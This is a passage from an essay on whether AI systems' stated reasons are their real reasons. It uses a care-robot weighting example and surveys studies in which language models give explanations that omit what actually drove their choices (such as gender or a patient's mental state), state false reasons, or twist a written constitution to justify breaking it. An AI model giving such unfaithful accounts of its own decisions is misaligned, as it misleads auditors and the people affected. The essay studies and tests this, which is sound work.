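One remedy is to fix the weights before any cases arise. A manager who can pick new weights for each patient can justify six pairs of verdicts on the minor and the vital dose. With a single set of weights, only three remain, apart from ties: accepting both refusals, notifying a nurse about both, or reminding the patient about the minor dose and notifying a nurse about the vital one. If the robot reminded one patient about a minor dose and accepted another's refusal of a vital one, the inspector would know that no single set of weights could explain both decisions.

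That wouldn't prove bad faith, because the scale may be too crude. Fixed weights also rule out accepting the minor refusal but calling a nurse about the vital one, which many people would find sensible. The manager could still redescribe the facts, so the home also needs fixed instructions for assigning the scores. A fixed ranking with fixed definitions offers the same protection.

In a machine that weighs duties explicitly, the stated reason for an action can also be its cause. Anderson and Anderson expect GenEth's clauses to give pointed, logical explanations of why a machine chose one action over another, because the machine uses those clauses to choose. But the stated reason may not be the cause when the clauses conflict. GenEth's driving principle sometimes ranks each of two actions above the other, so the car could cite a clause for whichever one it took. The real cause might be the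 order in which the program listed the actions.

The other remedy is to change the factor the machine cited and see whether the verdict changes. Suppose the strictly ranked robot calls a nurse about the minor dose and gives doing good as its reason. The inspector sets all three scores for doing good to 0, and the robot still calls the nurse, so the stated reason was false. When the inspector does the same with preventing harm, the robot accepts the refusal.

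This test can miss a real reason if two reasons are each strong enough to decide the action alone. With weights of 4 for preventing harm, 1 for autonomy and 4 for doing good, the robot notifies a nurse. It still does so if the inspector removes either preventing harm or doing good, but it accepts the refusal if both are removed. The inspector therefore has to change factors in combination too.

### Do language models give their real reasons?

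Such tests matter most for language models, because their weighing is hidden. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests a model's own account of what would have changed its answer. If the account is faithful, making that change should produce a different answer.

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) gave four language models, each with and without extended reasoning, choices between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option was low, medium or high on four attributes. The drugs, for example, differed in efficacy, safety, durability and how well patients kept to the treatment. The models had to choose an option and name the attribute that mattered most. Freedman and Toni then fitted a weighted sum to 400 problems for each theme and tested it on 100 new ones.

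The weighted sum predicted 80.4% of the models' choices on the new problems, so the models were weighing the attributes fairly consistently. But the attribute a model named had the most influence in the weighted sum only 61.0% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from picking one of the four at random. Some of the mismatches occurred when the top two attributes were close. When the named attribute was compared instead with the one that best explained the model's actual choice, the two differed 42.0% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two attributes were closest, and 11.0% of the time in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

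Freedman and Toni also removed one attribute at a time from 314 mismatches. Removing the attribute identified by the weighted sum changed the model's choice in 59.2% of them, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model had named. So in these cases, an outsider using a simple formula was better than the model at identifying what had influenced its choice.

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tested stated reasons on more realistic questions. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 compared a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It preferred the woman 74% of the time and cited age, skills and character. When the researchers swapped the two candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it still preferred the woman, now the older candidate, 70% of the time. None of its explanations mentioned gender.

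For the main experiments, they had another model edit one element of a question at a time, and measured how much each edit changed the answers. They compared this with how often the explanations implied that the element mattered. A score of 1 means that the two match perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated:

| Model | Questions that invite social bias | Medical exam questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
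| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

Each column is based on only 30 questions, so the scores are imprecise, and newer models have replaced all three. Still, the individual failures would worry a nursing home. One question described a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answer most, but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations and always mentioned her vital signs, which had much less effect.

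Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested this more directly. A model chose between short profiles and explained why it had rejected one, often saying that the profile lacked some fact. Rastogi added a sentence supplying that fact and asked again. In one case, a model said it had rejected a film because the profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence about the death, the model switched to that film and cited the new sentence. When Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence of similar length, the model kept its original choice.

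Over 387 such cases with three small open models, the stated reason had an effect. When only one of the two sentences made the model switch to the rival, it was the missing fact 3.57 times as often as the irrelevant sentence. But the effect was not statistically significant with three other models, or with six profiles instead of four. The strongest result was that an irrelevant sentence drew more switches when Rastogi put it in the rejected rival's profile than in one the model hadn't mentioned, which had nothing to do with the stated reasons. In an earlier pilot, about 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile already contained the fact the model said was missing.

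The reasons a model gives before a decision can differ from those it gives afterwards. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave many models 640 dilemmas about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The models appealed more to duties, such as treating everyone equally, when they reasoned before deciding, and more to consequences, such as the number of lives saved, when they decided first and explained afterwards. The later explanations may still be accurate, because reasoning first may change how a model decides. But an auditor who asks for reasons only after the verdict may get a different kind of reason than the model would have used if it had reasoned first.

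The best evidence on the other side comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), in which other models tried to predict a model's behaviour with and without its explanations. The explanations corrected between 11.0% and 36.5% of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong. This is compatible with Freedman and Toni's results, because a reason that is right 61% of the time is useful for forecasting but is still weak evidence about a particular patient.

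*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests suit language models poorly, because a model can give different answers to the same question. If a verdict changes after the question is edited, the cause might be chance rather than the edit. Rastogi removed the randomness from the models' choice of words, and when he repeated 1,264 questions without edits, none of the answers changed. Matton and colleagues instead collected 50 answers to each question. A nursing home investigating a robot whose model varies its answers randomly would also have to repeat each test many times.

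### Do written rules help?

Giving a language model written rules doesn't reliably make its reasons more truthful. Matton and colleagues found that an instruction to avoid stereotypes did not make the explanations more faithful, and in some cases made them less so. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) found that models trained towards one kind of behaviour, then given a written constitution requiring the opposite, increasingly twisted the constitution's principles to justify breaking it.

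A rule can also determine a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. Matton and colleagues asked which of two volunteers, a rich man and a low-income man, was generally incompetent. The GPT models almost always declined to choose and blamed the ambiguity of the question. When the researchers removed the income information, the question was no less ambiguous, but both models often picked the man who had asked for help. They had probably declined earlier because safety training had taught them to avoid judgements about social groups. Declining was sensible, but their stated reason was at best incomplete.

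Written rules are more useful when a separate program applies them. Freedman and Toni tried something close to this by asking each model, in a fresh conversation, to score how decisive each attribute was, then using a simple program to add up the scores for and against each option. They repeated each problem several times, varying the order of the attributes and of the two options. Pairs of verdicts on the same problem agreed 84% of the time with this method, compared with 73% when the models chose directly. The scores were no better than the models' direct answers at revealing what had driven the direct choices.

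But a designer could have the program decide by its total. The scores, whether ranked or weighed, would then be the real basis of the verdict, and anyone could check the calculation. The care robot could still score a patient's refusal as less autonomous because she was rude, and give her confusion as the reason, so an inspector would have to test the reasons for the scores too.
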